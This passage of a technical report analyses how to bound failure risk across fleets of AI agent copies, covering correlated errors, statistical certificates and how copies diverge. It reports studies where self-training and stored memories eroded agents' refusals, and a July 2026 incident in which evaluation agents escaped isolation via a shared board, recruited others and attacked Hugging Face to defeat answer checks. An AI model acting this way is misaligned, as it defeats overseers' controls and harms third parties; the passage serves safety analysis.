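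In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a compression program to detect regularities shared by two models' answers to open-ended prompts, then compared the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs with fewer shared regularities made fewer of the same errors, even after allowing for the models' ability and how similar their answers were in meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error averaged 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth. The association is modest (partial rank correlation −0.216), and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

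All these experiments give the agents or models the same questions or missions, so the results apply most directly to agents that vote or check one another's work. If 100 copies of a sound model serve different customers, their inputs differ and their failures may be much closer to independent. But if an attacker sends the same hostile message to every agent, the agents again share an input, as they did in the experiments.

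### Which way the error goes

Assuming independence can make a fleet look either safer or more dangerous than it is. For the two copies in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the measured and predicted results are:

| Outcome | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 59.7% | 38.1% |
| Exactly one fails | 4.0% | 47.3% |
| Both fail | 36.3% | 14.6% |

Positive dependence lowers the middle row and raises the other two by the same 21.6 percentage points, the covariance of the two failures.

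Assuming independence overstates the risk when a failure by either of two agents is enough to cause harm. The predicted risk is 61.9%, but the measured risk is 40.3%. The assumption understates the risk when harm requires both agents to fail, as when one checks the other. The same holds in larger fleets if learning that some agents succeeded never makes another agent's success less likely, and likewise for failures. For 100 agents, one minus the product of their success probabilities is then an upper limit on the risk that any agent fails, but the product of their failure probabilities is only a lower limit on the risk that all fail.

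Beaumaster and Schrater prove a more general result. Positive dependence between errors reduces the expected harm if each additional error does less harm when others have already occurred, and increases it if each does more. A system can contain both kinds of harm, as in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints. A team usually loses an important card only if every player misreads a teammate, so shared errors hurt. When the team has one life, any misreading can end the game, so shared errors also help. They predicted that shared errors would help overall in the one-life game, but the two effects cancelled out.

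Operators who assume that agents fail independently can underestimate the chance of a failed majority vote, and by a larger factor when each agent rarely fails. If three agents each fail 39% of the time, the vote fails 33.8% of the time under independence, while the preprint estimates about 37% for one joint distribution that matches its measurements. If each agent fails 1% of the time, the vote fails 0.03% of the time under independence but 1% of the time if the agents always fail together, which is about 34 times as often.

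Adding voters does not remove the risk that all the agents fail together. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a simple model in which all voting agents share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise have independent outcomes. If each agent fails with probability p, a majority fails with probability at least ρp, however many agents vote. For p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, this lower bound is 0.5%. Liu and colleagues tested their theory only in synthetic simulations, not with real agents.

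### Bounds that allow any dependence

An analyst who knows only each agent's reliability, its probability of success, can still limit the probability that all of them succeed. For m agents with reliabilities p₁ to p_m, the Fréchet bounds are

max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, p_m).

The lower bound is the union bound in another form. The upper bound holds because the agents cannot all succeed together more often than the least reliable one succeeds. Each bound is attained by some joint distribution, so neither can be improved without more information.

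If four agents are each 75% reliable, their reliabilities sum to 3, and the lower bound on the probability that all four succeed is 3 − 3 = 0. That probability can be anything from 0 to 75%. It is 0 if exactly one agent fails on every mission and each agent fails on a quarter of the missions. For m agents, the lower bound is 0 whenever their average reliability is at most 1 − 1/m.

For 100 agents that are each 99.9% reliable, the lower bound on the probability that none fails is still useful. It is 100 × 0.999 − 99 = 0.9, which matches the union bound of 10% on the risk of any failure.

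The same formula, applied to failure probabilities, gives bounds on the risk that every agent fails. For the four agents that are each 75% reliable, this risk is between 0 and 25%. It would be 0.4% if their failures were independent. Without evidence about joint failures, an operator who relies on the four agents to back one another up can therefore claim no more than 75% reliability, the same as for a single agent.

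### Adding measured joint outcomes

Tests in which agents work on the same missions can provide that evidence. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of missions, and any two both succeed on 46.5%. Based on the individual success rates alone, the Fréchet lower bound for all three succeeding is 0. But agent 1's successes include the 46.5% of missions on which agent 2 also succeeds and the 46.5% on which agent 3 also succeeds. Because agent 1 succeeds on only 60% of missions, these two sets must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of all missions, and all three agents succeed on those.

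*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* extends this reasoning to more agents with a linear program, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the 2ᵐ possible patterns of success and failure among m agents. They must be nonnegative, add up to 1, and match the measured success rates of single agents and groups. The program finds the lowest probability that all m agents succeed under these constraints. It requires no assumption about how the agents depend on one another, and no method can prove a higher value from the same rates.

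Measured rates have sampling errors, so the program lets each rate vary within a confidence interval. The intervals are wide enough that there is at least a 95% probability that every interval contains its true rate. The resulting minimum is a certified floor, a lower limit on the probability of complete success that holds with 95% confidence if the missions are independent draws from the same distribution.

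The researchers applied the method to four copies of one model on 717 missions. All four succeeded on 53.3% of them.

| Success rates used | Possible range without sampling error | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.2455 |
| Single agents, pairs and groups of three | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.4116 |

Adding the groups of three raised the floor by 16.6 percentage points without any new missions. The range in the middle column is already narrow, so most of the remaining gap below 53.3% comes from allowing for sampling error in every rate at once.

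If all four agents worked on the same missions, as they did here, the operator can count the missions on which all four succeeded. With 382 such missions out of 717, this gives a 95% floor of about 0.50, well above 0.4116. The linear program is useful when an operator has tested pairs or small groups together but never the whole set.

For 100 agents, the program would have 2¹⁰⁰ unknowns, or about 10³⁰. But if the agents are exchangeable, only the number of failures matters, which leaves 101 unknowns. Suppose the analyst also knows that, in the example fleet, the probability of any given pair of agents both failing in the same month is at most one in a million, as it would be if they failed independently. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of agents, so the expected number of pairs in which both fail is at most 0.0099. A month with ten or more failures has at least 10 × 9 = 90 such pairs,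 so the probability of such a month is at most 0.0099/90, or 0.011%, compared with a limit of 1% without the information about pairs.

Collecting that evidence takes a lot of testing, because a limit of one in a million at 95% confidence requires about three million independent monthly tests of a pair without a joint failure. Information about pairs also does little to limit the probability of at least one failure. In the hidden-flaw fleet, any two agents fail together with probability 0.0001. Knowing this exactly lowers the limit on the probability of at least one failure only from 10% to 9.0%, although the true probability is about 1%.

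### When more data makes a fitted model worse

Analysts often fit a model of the dependence instead and calculate the missing probabilities from it. In a Gaussian copula, the agents have correlated, normally distributed hidden scores, and an agent fails when its score falls below a threshold. An analyst can choose the thresholds and correlations to match the measured failure rates of single agents and pairs.

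The rates for single agents and pairs don't determine the probabilities for larger groups. In the example with three agents, a Gaussian copula that matches those rates gives a 39.2% probability that all three succeed. Another joint distribution with exactly the same rates gives only 33.0%, and no amount of data on single agents and pairs can distinguish the two.

The preprint proves that a confidence limit from the wrong model eventually fails. As the sample grows, the limit moves closer to the model's value of 39.2%, and once it passes 33.0% it is too high. The researchers simulated data from the second distribution and calculated supposedly 95% floors from the fitted copula, with 200 simulated samples of each size:

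| Missions per sample | Floors that were valid |
|---|---|
| 250 | 36% |
| 500 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 1% |

When the data really came from a Gaussian copula, 94% to 96% of the floors were valid. The floors from the linear program were valid in every simulation of both kinds.

The researchers chose the second distribution as the worst case, so the simulation doesn't show how far real models depart from a Gaussian copula. Chen's data provide some evidence of a departure, since all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the mathematics questions, while a Gaussian copula predicts 2.1% with one common correlation and 2.3% with a separate correlation for every pair. The size of the gap is uncertain because all the models failed on only 17 questions. For the copula with one common correlation, the 90% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted failures is 1.7 to 3.4.

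Chen attributes the gap to questions that every model gets wrong. If these make up a fixed share of all questions, the probability that all models fail never drops below that share, however many models there are. In a Gaussian copula with one common correlation below 1, that probability approaches zero as the number of models grows. In random subsets of Chen's models, the copula was accurate for pairs but steadily less accurate for larger groups. An analyst who fits such a copula to pairs of agents and uses it for a fleet of 100 should therefore expect to underestimate the risk of very large joint failures.

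### A certificate that allows continuous monitoring

Operators also watch results as they arrive and may stop testing as soon as the numbers look good. An ordinary 95% limit assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so repeated checking raises the chance of a false certificate above 5%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* offers a separate certificate that remains valid however often the operator checks.

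The method works like a series of bets. To show that a group of agents succeeds on more than 80% of missions, start with a score of 1. Multiply it by 1.125 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure. If the next mission succeeds with probability 0.8, the expected factor is

0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1,

and for any lower probability it is less than 1. So if no mission ever has more than an 80% chance of success, given everything that has happened so far, the score cannot grow on average. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then limits the probability that the score ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5%. The operator can check the score after every mission and issue the certificate once it reaches 20.

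Other factors also work, as long as the expected factor is at most 1 when the success probability is 0.8. Larger bets raise the score faster after successes but lower it more after a failure. The researchers simulated 8,000 sequences of 500 missions with a true success rate of exactly 80%, using six sizes of bet. At most 4.7% of the sequences received a false certificate.

Within a mission, the agents' failures can depend on one another in any way, because the score uses only the group's result. But dependence between missions can make a certificate misleading. If a coin toss before launch decides whether all missions succeed or all fail, each mission has a 50% chance of success. A test for a chance above 50% would still issue a certificate half the time, and that certificate would describe only the version the coin toss produced.

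Monitoring does not much reduce the number of runs needed to rule out rare failures. For a target of 99.9%, even the largest possible bet multiplies the score by only about 1.001 after each success, so reaching a score of 20 takes about 3,000 successes in a row, close to the 2,995 failure-free runs required by the ordinary calculation.

The certificate also stays in force after the score falls. In one test, the researchers fed the program 340 consecutive failures after it had issued a certificate, and the program did not withdraw it, which is mathematically valid. The guarantee covers only the evidence collected until the score reached 20, so an operator needs a different test to detect whether the agents have since become less reliable.

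## How copies diverge after deployment and which premises fail

Copies of an agent are identical at launch, but many agents change as they work. Divergence is any lasting change after launch that makes copies behave differently from one another. A proof that was correct at launch can then give the wrong bound, because its template may no longer describe the agents, or they may no longer be symmetric or independent.

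Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent by four components that can change: its language model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. If θ stands for these components, τ for what the agent did on a task and r for the feedback it received, the agent after the task is

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r),

where f is the update rule. Two copies start with the same θ and the same f, but they become different once they store the results of different tasks. They can even diverge on the same task, if random word choices lead them to different solutions and each stores its own.

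### Training, memory and tools

If each copy continues to train on its own work, the copies end up with different weights. Shao and colleagues tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that train on tasks they generate themselves. Every model scored worse on safety benchmarks after this training. Safety declined gradually in two models that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps. An agent that operates a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites. Nobody had chosen harmful training data, unlike in earlier work where researchers deliberately fine-tuned models on insecure examples.

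Memory can change an agent's behaviour even if its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B do three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down strategies that worked. They then gave it harmful coding requests, with and without these notes.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

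These figures are rates per harmful request, so the effect on monthly risk depends on how often such requests arrive. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of receiving one harmful request in a month, and the agents fail independently. The probability that at least one attack succeeds is 0.6% without the memory and 18.6% with it.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested agents using seven models. The agents first did harmless web or household tasks and stored what they had learned, while their weights stayed fixed. Afterward, the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an agent carried out, rose for every model on all three benchmarks.

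A longer prompt can itself affect a model, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The rates for harmful browser tasks show that length explains little of the increase:

| Model | Before | With stored experience | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
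| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to the notes, which describe how to complete tasks but rarely when to refuse them. Retrieving more notes per task made the agents even less safe. The attack success rate rose sharply early on and then levelled off, although safety declined further in tests of more than 800 steps. A newly launched copy may therefore be safer than one that has worked for weeks, even if every copy changes in the same way on average.

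Copies can also diverge through the tools they create or adopt. Shao and colleagues report that agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time. A copy that keeps such a tool can use it on every later task, while a copy that never needed the tool does not have it.

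A stored change can stay hidden for a long time. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, points out that a memory or skill may have no influence until the agent retrieves it for a later task. Two copies can therefore pass the same test even though one holds a harmful memory that the test did not trigger. The survey found little evidence on whether repairs last once agents continue to adapt.

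### Updates and roles

Operators create differences between copies when they update a fleet in stages. If an operator updates 10 agents a day in a fleet of 100, the fleet runs a mixture of versions for more than a week. The new version may also run with memories that the old version saved, and tests of a freshly installed agent do not cover that combination.

Agents that exchange messages can also take up different roles. If one copy starts assigning work and the others follow its instructions, its errors affect more agents than theirs do. The operator may not have planned this role, so it may be missing from the template. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, described below, is the best-documented example.

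### What before-and-after tests leave out

The memory experiments compare an agent before and after it gained experience. This comparison shows that behaviour can change substantially, but it doesn't measure how much copies with separate experiences differ. The coding agent's 20.6% is the result for one accumulated memory, so a second copy that worked on other repairs might have stayed near 0.6% or reached 40%.

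Zhao and colleagues came closer to comparing copies by giving agents different mixtures of experience with harmful tasks. Memories of carrying out such tasks made agents less safe, while memories of refusing them limited the decline but also led agents to refuse harmless requests. Two copies could therefore diverge, with one becoming too willing to act and the other too cautious. But the researchers chose these mixtures, so the results don't show how often each would arise in a working fleet.

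Shao and colleagues likewise wrote 40 test histories by hand, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one of their examples, a service agent learns from past ratings that refunds please customers and starts offering them to people who have not asked. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had worked well in the past but harmed the interests of the user or the business. All these models now have successors, and the experiment did not measure how many copies would acquire a misleading history.

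### One bad copy among 100

The difference between a typical copy and the whole fleet can be large. Suppose that after some months 99 agents each fail with probability 0.0005 a month and one fails with probability 0.05, all independently. An operator who tests a typical copy thoroughly will measure 0.0005 and predict that at least one of the 100 agents fails with probability

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

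The true probability is

1 − 0.9995⁹⁹ × 0.95 ≈ 9.6%.

One agent in a hundred has doubled the fleet's risk. More runs of the tested copy would not reveal the error, because they would only give a more precise estimate of that copy's own figure, 0.0005. Choosing the test copy at random helps little, because 99% of the time it will be a typical one.

The average risk per agent is (99 × 0.0005 + 0.05)/100 = 0.000995, almost the same as in the original example fleet. If the operator knew this average, the union bound would give a valid limit of 9.95%. The operator's mistake is using a typical copy's risk as the average. Tests of one copy do not bound the risk of the others, so the operator would still predict 4.9% even if the bad copy were certain to fail.

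### Copies that change by the same random process

Now suppose that every copy has a 1% chance each month, independently of the others, of storing a harmful memory. The memory raises its monthly risk from 0.0005 to 0.05 and stays until the operator removes it. An analyst who does not know which copies have such a memory has no reason to treat any two of them differently. After the first month, each has a risk of

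0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000995.

The outcomes are still exchangeable, and in this example also independent, so a check for symmetry would not detect the problem at any point. The problem is that the template still contains 0.0005, which gives a 4.9% chance of at least one failure in the second month, when the true figure is 9.5%. After a year of such changes, each copy has an 11% chance of holding a harmful memory, and the chance that at least one agent fails during the next month is 46%.

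Exchangeability also depends on what the analyst knows. Suppose exactly one of the 100 copies is bad and nobody knows which. If agent 17 fails and the operator restarts it with its memory intact, the probability that it is the bad copy rises from 1% to about 50%. Its expected risk for the next month becomes 2.5%, compared with about 0.075% for each of the others. The copies are no longer exchangeable, because swapping agents 17 and 63 would change the predicted probabilities.

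The analyst could also lose exchangeability by reading the logs. If they show that only agent 17 processed a misleading document, the analyst can no longer treat its future failures as interchangeable with those of the other agents. Ignoring the logs would restore the model's symmetry but discard evidence about which agent is dangerous.

### Copies with known differences

If an operator knows that 50 agents run an old version and 50 run a new one, the outcomes may still be exchangeable within each version, but not across the fleet. An exact model then has to count the two groups separately. With three local states per agent, each group has C(52, 50) = 1,326 possible sets of counts, so the fleet has 1,326², or about 1.8 million. A fleet of 100 interchangeable agents has only 5,151.

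| Groups of agents | Counted states |
|---|---|
| One group of 100 | 5,151 |
| Two groups of 50 | 1.8 million |
| Four groups of 25 | 15 billion |
| Ten groups of ten | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 different agents | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ |

Four groups already produce more than the 10⁷ to 10⁸ states that PRISM's faster method could handle in 2006. More detailed records make the problem worse by adding groups. An operator who knows only each agent's software version has a few large groups, but one who also groups agents by customers, age and tools may end up with 100 groups of one agent each.

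These figures apply if no agent changes group during the period. If agents switch from the old version to the new one during that time, the version becomes part of each agent's local state. With three conditions and two versions, each agent has six possible local states, and the fleet has 97 million counted states. All 100 agents are then interchangeable again, as in the earlier example where the local state included the coordinator's role.

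### The price of putting memory into the state

The same repair works for memory in principle. If the local state includes everything an agent has stored, two agents with different memories are in different local states of the same template. If every agent starts with an empty memory, the initial state is also symmetric.

A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ possible contents, so an agent that can be working, degraded or failed has 3 × 2ᵇ local states. The number of counted states for 100 agents follows from the formula given earlier:

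| Memory per agent | Local states per agent | Counted states for 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5,151 |
| 1 bit | 6 | 97 million |
| 2 bits | 12 | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20 bits | 3,145,728 | 6 × 10⁴⁹¹ |

Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. Counting the agents in each local state reduces the number of global states from about 6 × 10⁶⁴⁹ to 6 × 10⁴⁹¹, which is still too many for any computer to handle. The abstraction that covers every fleet size is also too large, because 3,145,728 local states allow about 10⁹⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰ sets of occupied states.

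Even with unlimited computing power, the analyst would need to know how dangerous each possible memory state is. A 20-bit memory has 1,048,576 possible states. Showing with 95% confidence that the monthly risk is at most 0.001 for one state takes 2,995 failure-free runs, so testing every state separately would take about 3.1 billion runs. The analyst can merge states that produce the same behaviour, but first has to establish which ones do.

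### Copies that learn from one another

Copies that share a memory may stay alike while the whole fleet changes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term collective evolution for a population of agents that share knowledge and change through mutual influence. If all copies read and write the same store, they can remain interchangeable because each has access to the same lessons, but their failures are no longer independent.

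Suppose again that each of 100 copies has a 1% chance of writing a harmful memory during the first month. If memories are private, only the agent that wrote it has the higher risk of 0.05. If all copies use one store, a single harmful memory raises everyone's risk. The probability that at least one copy writes such a memory is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The fleet's risks in the second month are then very different:

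| | Private memories | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | 9.5% | 65% |
| At least five failures | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 36% |

This case is unfavourable because every copy uses the harmful memory and nobody removes it. Sharing can also help if the store spreads a useful warning. Either way, tests of copies with separate memories do not predict how the connected fleet will behave.

Sharing can amplify chance events even when no memory is itself harmful. Suppose the store starts with two lessons, "act at once" and "check first". Before each task, an agent picks a stored lesson at random, follows it and adds another copy of it to the store. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. Over many tasks, the share of "act at once" lessons settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

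The probability that the agents act at once on all of the first 100 tasks is 1/101, or about 1%. If each choice were independent and equally likely to go either way, it would be about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Two fleets with the same weights and the same starting lessons can therefore develop opposite habits, while the agents within each fleet behave alike. Because the choices are exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem applies, and each fleet's habit is the shared, randomly drawn probability in that theorem.

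### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Any fleet model that assumed isolated agents would have been wrong once they began to communicate.

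The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

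Grouped by weights alone, these agents fall into two groups, but their tasks and time limits also differed. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents assigned these tasks had more reason to look for outside help, so agents with different tasks were not interchangeable.

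Taking on different roles made the agents more unequal. One agent joined the board about ten hours after it began, with the same task as the board's founder but more of its budget left. The founder handed over its findings, and the newcomer became a central coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active, compared with about 0.3% if the roughly 300 agents on the board had sent equal shares. Other agents passed its assignments on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some long-running agents became recruiters and persuaded others to take part in experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. METR identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack itself.

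A template written before the evaluation would have needed to include these roles among its local states, along with the probability that an agent takes up each one. The coordinator's history also mattered, because that agent had inherited work from an earlier one. No one could have predicted from their shared task alone which of the two agents would direct hundreds of others.

METR's figures are somewhat uncertain. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, found errors in its work and expect they missed others. They estimate their data cover slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. The number of attackers is also unclear. METR's published data file gives a total of 688, but Graber found a recorded start of an attack for only 684 of the file's 1,206 agents.

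### Who behaved alike

The records allow comparisons between copies over the same few days, unlike the before-and-after experiments. Of the 1,206 agents, 57% joined the attack, but the share depended strongly on when an agent was running. In Graber's analysis, 618 of the 704 agents still running after about 11:00 UTC on 11 July took part (88%), compared with 66 of the 502 whose runs had ended by then (13%).

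Part of this gap exists because agents whose runs had ended could not respond to later events. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined it. Agents in similar circumstances therefore behaved much more alike than the fleet as a whole.

Graber divides the agents into about a dozen that made discoveries and directed others, roughly 100 that reproduced and packaged the discoveries, and roughly 700 that used the results. Graber treats only the last group as exchangeable and models it with a mean-field game. A mean-field game, like the mean-field limit, assumes that no single agent has much influence on the population. A coordinator that directs hundreds of agents violates this assumption.

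Graber's first version of the model generated the discoveries itself, making them more frequent as more agents attacked. It got the order of events wrong, with the agents' ability rising a median of 20 hours after participation jumped. Only a few agents made the actual discoveries, so the number of agents searching was a poor guide to when the next would come. Later versions take the times of six discoveries from the record and model only how the other agents responded.

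In the simplest of these versions, an agent joins the attack if it believes strongly enough that the evaluation checks how agents obtain their answers, because it then has more to gain from defeating the check. Let π be the probability it gives to such a check, ψ the rate at which it expects an attack to succeed and η the rate at which it expects someone to stop it. The agent attacks if

π > η / (ψ + η).

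With η = 0.001 and ψ = 0.0001 per hour, an agent joins the attack only if π is above 0.91. Each discovery doubles ψ, so after six discoveries the threshold is 0.14. Agents with π above 0.91 attack from the start, others join as discoveries lower the threshold, and those with π below 0.14 never join.

The record has a similar pattern. For 32 hours about 22% of the agents on the board were attacking, and over the next 13 hours or so the share rose to about 92%. If all agents in the model hold the same belief, too many join at once. Every such version that matched the total number of attackers had at least 260 joining in a single hour, compared with 100 in the busiest hour of the record. With a range of beliefs, the model reproduced five of the six features that Graber compared. The exception was the final level of participation, which was 83% in the model and 92% in the record.

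The fit is evidence that the copies differed in some way, but it does not establish that their beliefs differed. Nobody measured those beliefs, and Graber chose their distribution to match the record. A version in which the agents share one belief but learn of each discovery at different times also explains why they joined gradually, though not why about a fifth of them were already attacking during the earlier 32 hours.

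In the simple-threshold version, the agents do not influence one another. They join at similar times because they all learn of the same discoveries.

Graber also proposes a test of whether the responders were exchangeable. It would compare agents that had received instructions from a coordinator with agents that had not, among those that reached the board in the same hour with the same remaining budget. If the instructed agents attacked earlier or more often, the group was not exchangeable. The published data do not record which agents received such instructions. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 were acting on a direct assignment from another agent, so the question affects a substantial minority.

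The incident counts as one observation for estimating the risk of future fleets, because all 1,206 agents used the same board and learned of the same discoveries. If each agent had joined independently with probability 57%, about 95% of repeated evaluations would have between 650 and 718 attackers. In Graber's model, a repeat in which nobody made the discoveries would have far fewer attackers, since only the agents with the strongest beliefs would attack.

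## Restoring a bound for a fleet whose agents differ

When copies have diverged, an operator can still bound the fleet's risk without modelling every agent separately. Each method replaces the assumption that the copies are identical with a different one, and most give a weaker bound than the original.

### Grouping agents by type

If agents differ in a known and lasting way, such as their software version, an analyst can treat agents of the same type as interchangeable. Counting each type separately, as described earlier, raises the example fleet's 5,151 states to 1,758,276 for two types of 50, 223 million for three types of nearly equal size, and about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for ten types of ten. The count for three types already exceeds what PRISM's faster method could handle in 2006.

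The counter abstraction for fleets of every size scales better with the number of types, because it records only which local states are occupied. Lomuscio and Pirovano note that their framework extends to any finite number of templates. Ten types with three local states each give at most 2³⁰ (about a billion) sets of occupied states, regardless of the number of agents. However, the abstraction loses accuracy, as described earlier.

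Having more types of agent also requires more testing. Suppose the operator wants a separate limit of 0.001 for each of ten types, with 95% confidence that all ten limits are correct. A simple method is to test each type at 99.5% confidence, which takes 5,296 failure-free runs per type, or 52,960 in total. A single type would need 2,995.

Grouping works only if the operator can tell which type an agent belongs to and the agents within each type are alike. It suits differences in version or assigned role, but not differences in private memories.

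### One template that covers a range

An analyst can also keep a single template and make it broad enough to include every agent. Suppose the agents' monthly failure probabilities lie between 0.0005 and 0.002. The template then offers two actions, which fail with probabilities 0.0005 and 0.002, and the scheduler can mix them to produce any probability in between. All 100 copies of this template are interchangeable, even though the real agents differ. The choice between actions adds no local states, so a template with three local states still needs only 5,151 counted states.

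The resulting bound treats every agent as if it were the worst. If failures are independent, raising the limit per agent from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the probability of at least one failure from 9.5% to

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18.1%.

If we can't assume that failures are independent, we have to use the union bound, which rises from 10% to 20%. If only one agent had a risk of 0.002 and the other 99 had 0.001, the true probability of at least one failure would be 9.6%, assuming independent failures.

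A single extreme agent can make the method useless. To cover the bad copy from the earlier example, which fails with probability 0.05, the range has to extend to 0.05 for every agent, and the bound rises to 99.4%. An analyst who can show that at most one agent is that bad can model it separately and keep the narrow range for the rest. This model has 15,150 states, and with a failure probability of 0.0005 for each of the other 99 agents, the union bound is 9.95%.

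The range must hold in every situation the agents meet, including after they learn. A sandbox that blocks an action sets a firm limit, but the range for a language model's choices among permitted actions usually has to come from tests.

### Small changes at every step

Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* that even an infinitesimal change in one transition probability can stop two states from being equivalent. If agent 17 fails with probability 0.001 and agent 63 with probability 0.0010001, they are no longer exactly symmetric, and an exact method has to treat them as different. A perturbation bound lets us merge them anyway and limit the resulting error.

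The bound uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose that from every state, the next-state distributions of the original agent and the changed agent are at most ε apart. An analyst can then imagine running the two side by side with linked random choices, so that whenever they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. They stay together for T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. As long as they stay together, either both fail or neither does, so their failure probabilities differ by at most

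1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε.

In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) prove this limit for a more general way of matching states and show that no smaller limit holds in every case. They note that the limit extends to MDPs if the comparison covers every scheduler.

Over 1,000 steps, a per-step change of ε = 0.00001 can increase an agent's risk by as much as 0.01, which is ten times the original limit of 0.001. The limit per agent becomes 0.011, and the union bound for 100 agents exceeds 100%. To keep the added risk within 0.001, the change must be at most one in a million per step. If that change were one harmful action in a million steps, an operator would have to watch about three million steps for a 95% chance of seeing it.

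An analyst can get a tighter bound by counting only the steps that the change affects. In the barrier certificate example, a working agent becomes degraded with probability 0.001 per task and stays degraded for about two tasks on average, so over 1,000 tasks it spends about two in that state. If an update alters only the behaviour of degraded agents, the added risk is at most about 2ε, rather than 1,000ε.

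The deadline is essential. Suppose an agent completes its job with probability 0.00001 at each step and never fails, while a changed copy completes it at the same rate but also fails with probability 0.00001 at each step. The two differ by only 0.00001 per step, but without a deadline the changed copy has a 50% chance of failing. With a long deadline, the perturbation bound can greatly overstate the difference. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, a 2025 paper, explains that such bounds approach 1 as time passes because they assume the largest possible error throughout, even for runs that have already ended.

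### Differential equations for agents that all differ

The mean-field limit described earlier needs large groups of similar agents. *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (Allmeier and Gast, 2021) shows that a similar approximation works even if no two agents are alike. This approximation has one equation for each local state of each agent, so 100 agents with three local states each need 300 equations, while the exact model has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ states.

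For example, take the earlier fleet in which each failed agent makes the others more likely to fail, with b = 2. Let 99 agents have a base failure rate of 0.0005 a month and one have a rate of 0.05. The equations give the bad agent a 5.1% probability of failing in the first month and each of the others 0.27%. That 0.27% is more than five times the 0.05% for an isolated agent, mostly because the bad agent may fail and its work would then pass to the others.

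For n agents, the error in each agent's probability of being in a given state is of order 1/n. A correction term reduces the error to order 1/n², but adds about 90,000 equations for the 100-agent fleet. When Allmeier and Gast tested both methods on a model of a computer cache with 100 stored items, the basic method took 60 milliseconds and the corrected one took 14 seconds. With 300 items, the corrected calculation did not finish within 30 seconds.

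The theorem has several conditions:

- Each agent has finitely many local states.
- Each transition involves at most a fixed number of agents, however large the fleet is.
- The rate at which any particular group of d agents interacts is at most a constant divided by nᵈ⁻¹.
- The result applies at a fixed time, and the constant in the error can depend on that time, the number of local states and the largest rate.

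The third condition excludes a coordinator that influences every other agent at a fixed rate, like the coordinators in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It also excludes the ring of agents that share files with their neighbours.

Like the ordinary mean-field limit, the result is an estimate and not a safety bound, because the theorem gives no numerical value for the constant. For 100 agents, an error of order 1/n could easily exceed the 0.27% in the example.

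### Reclaiming a proof after a local change

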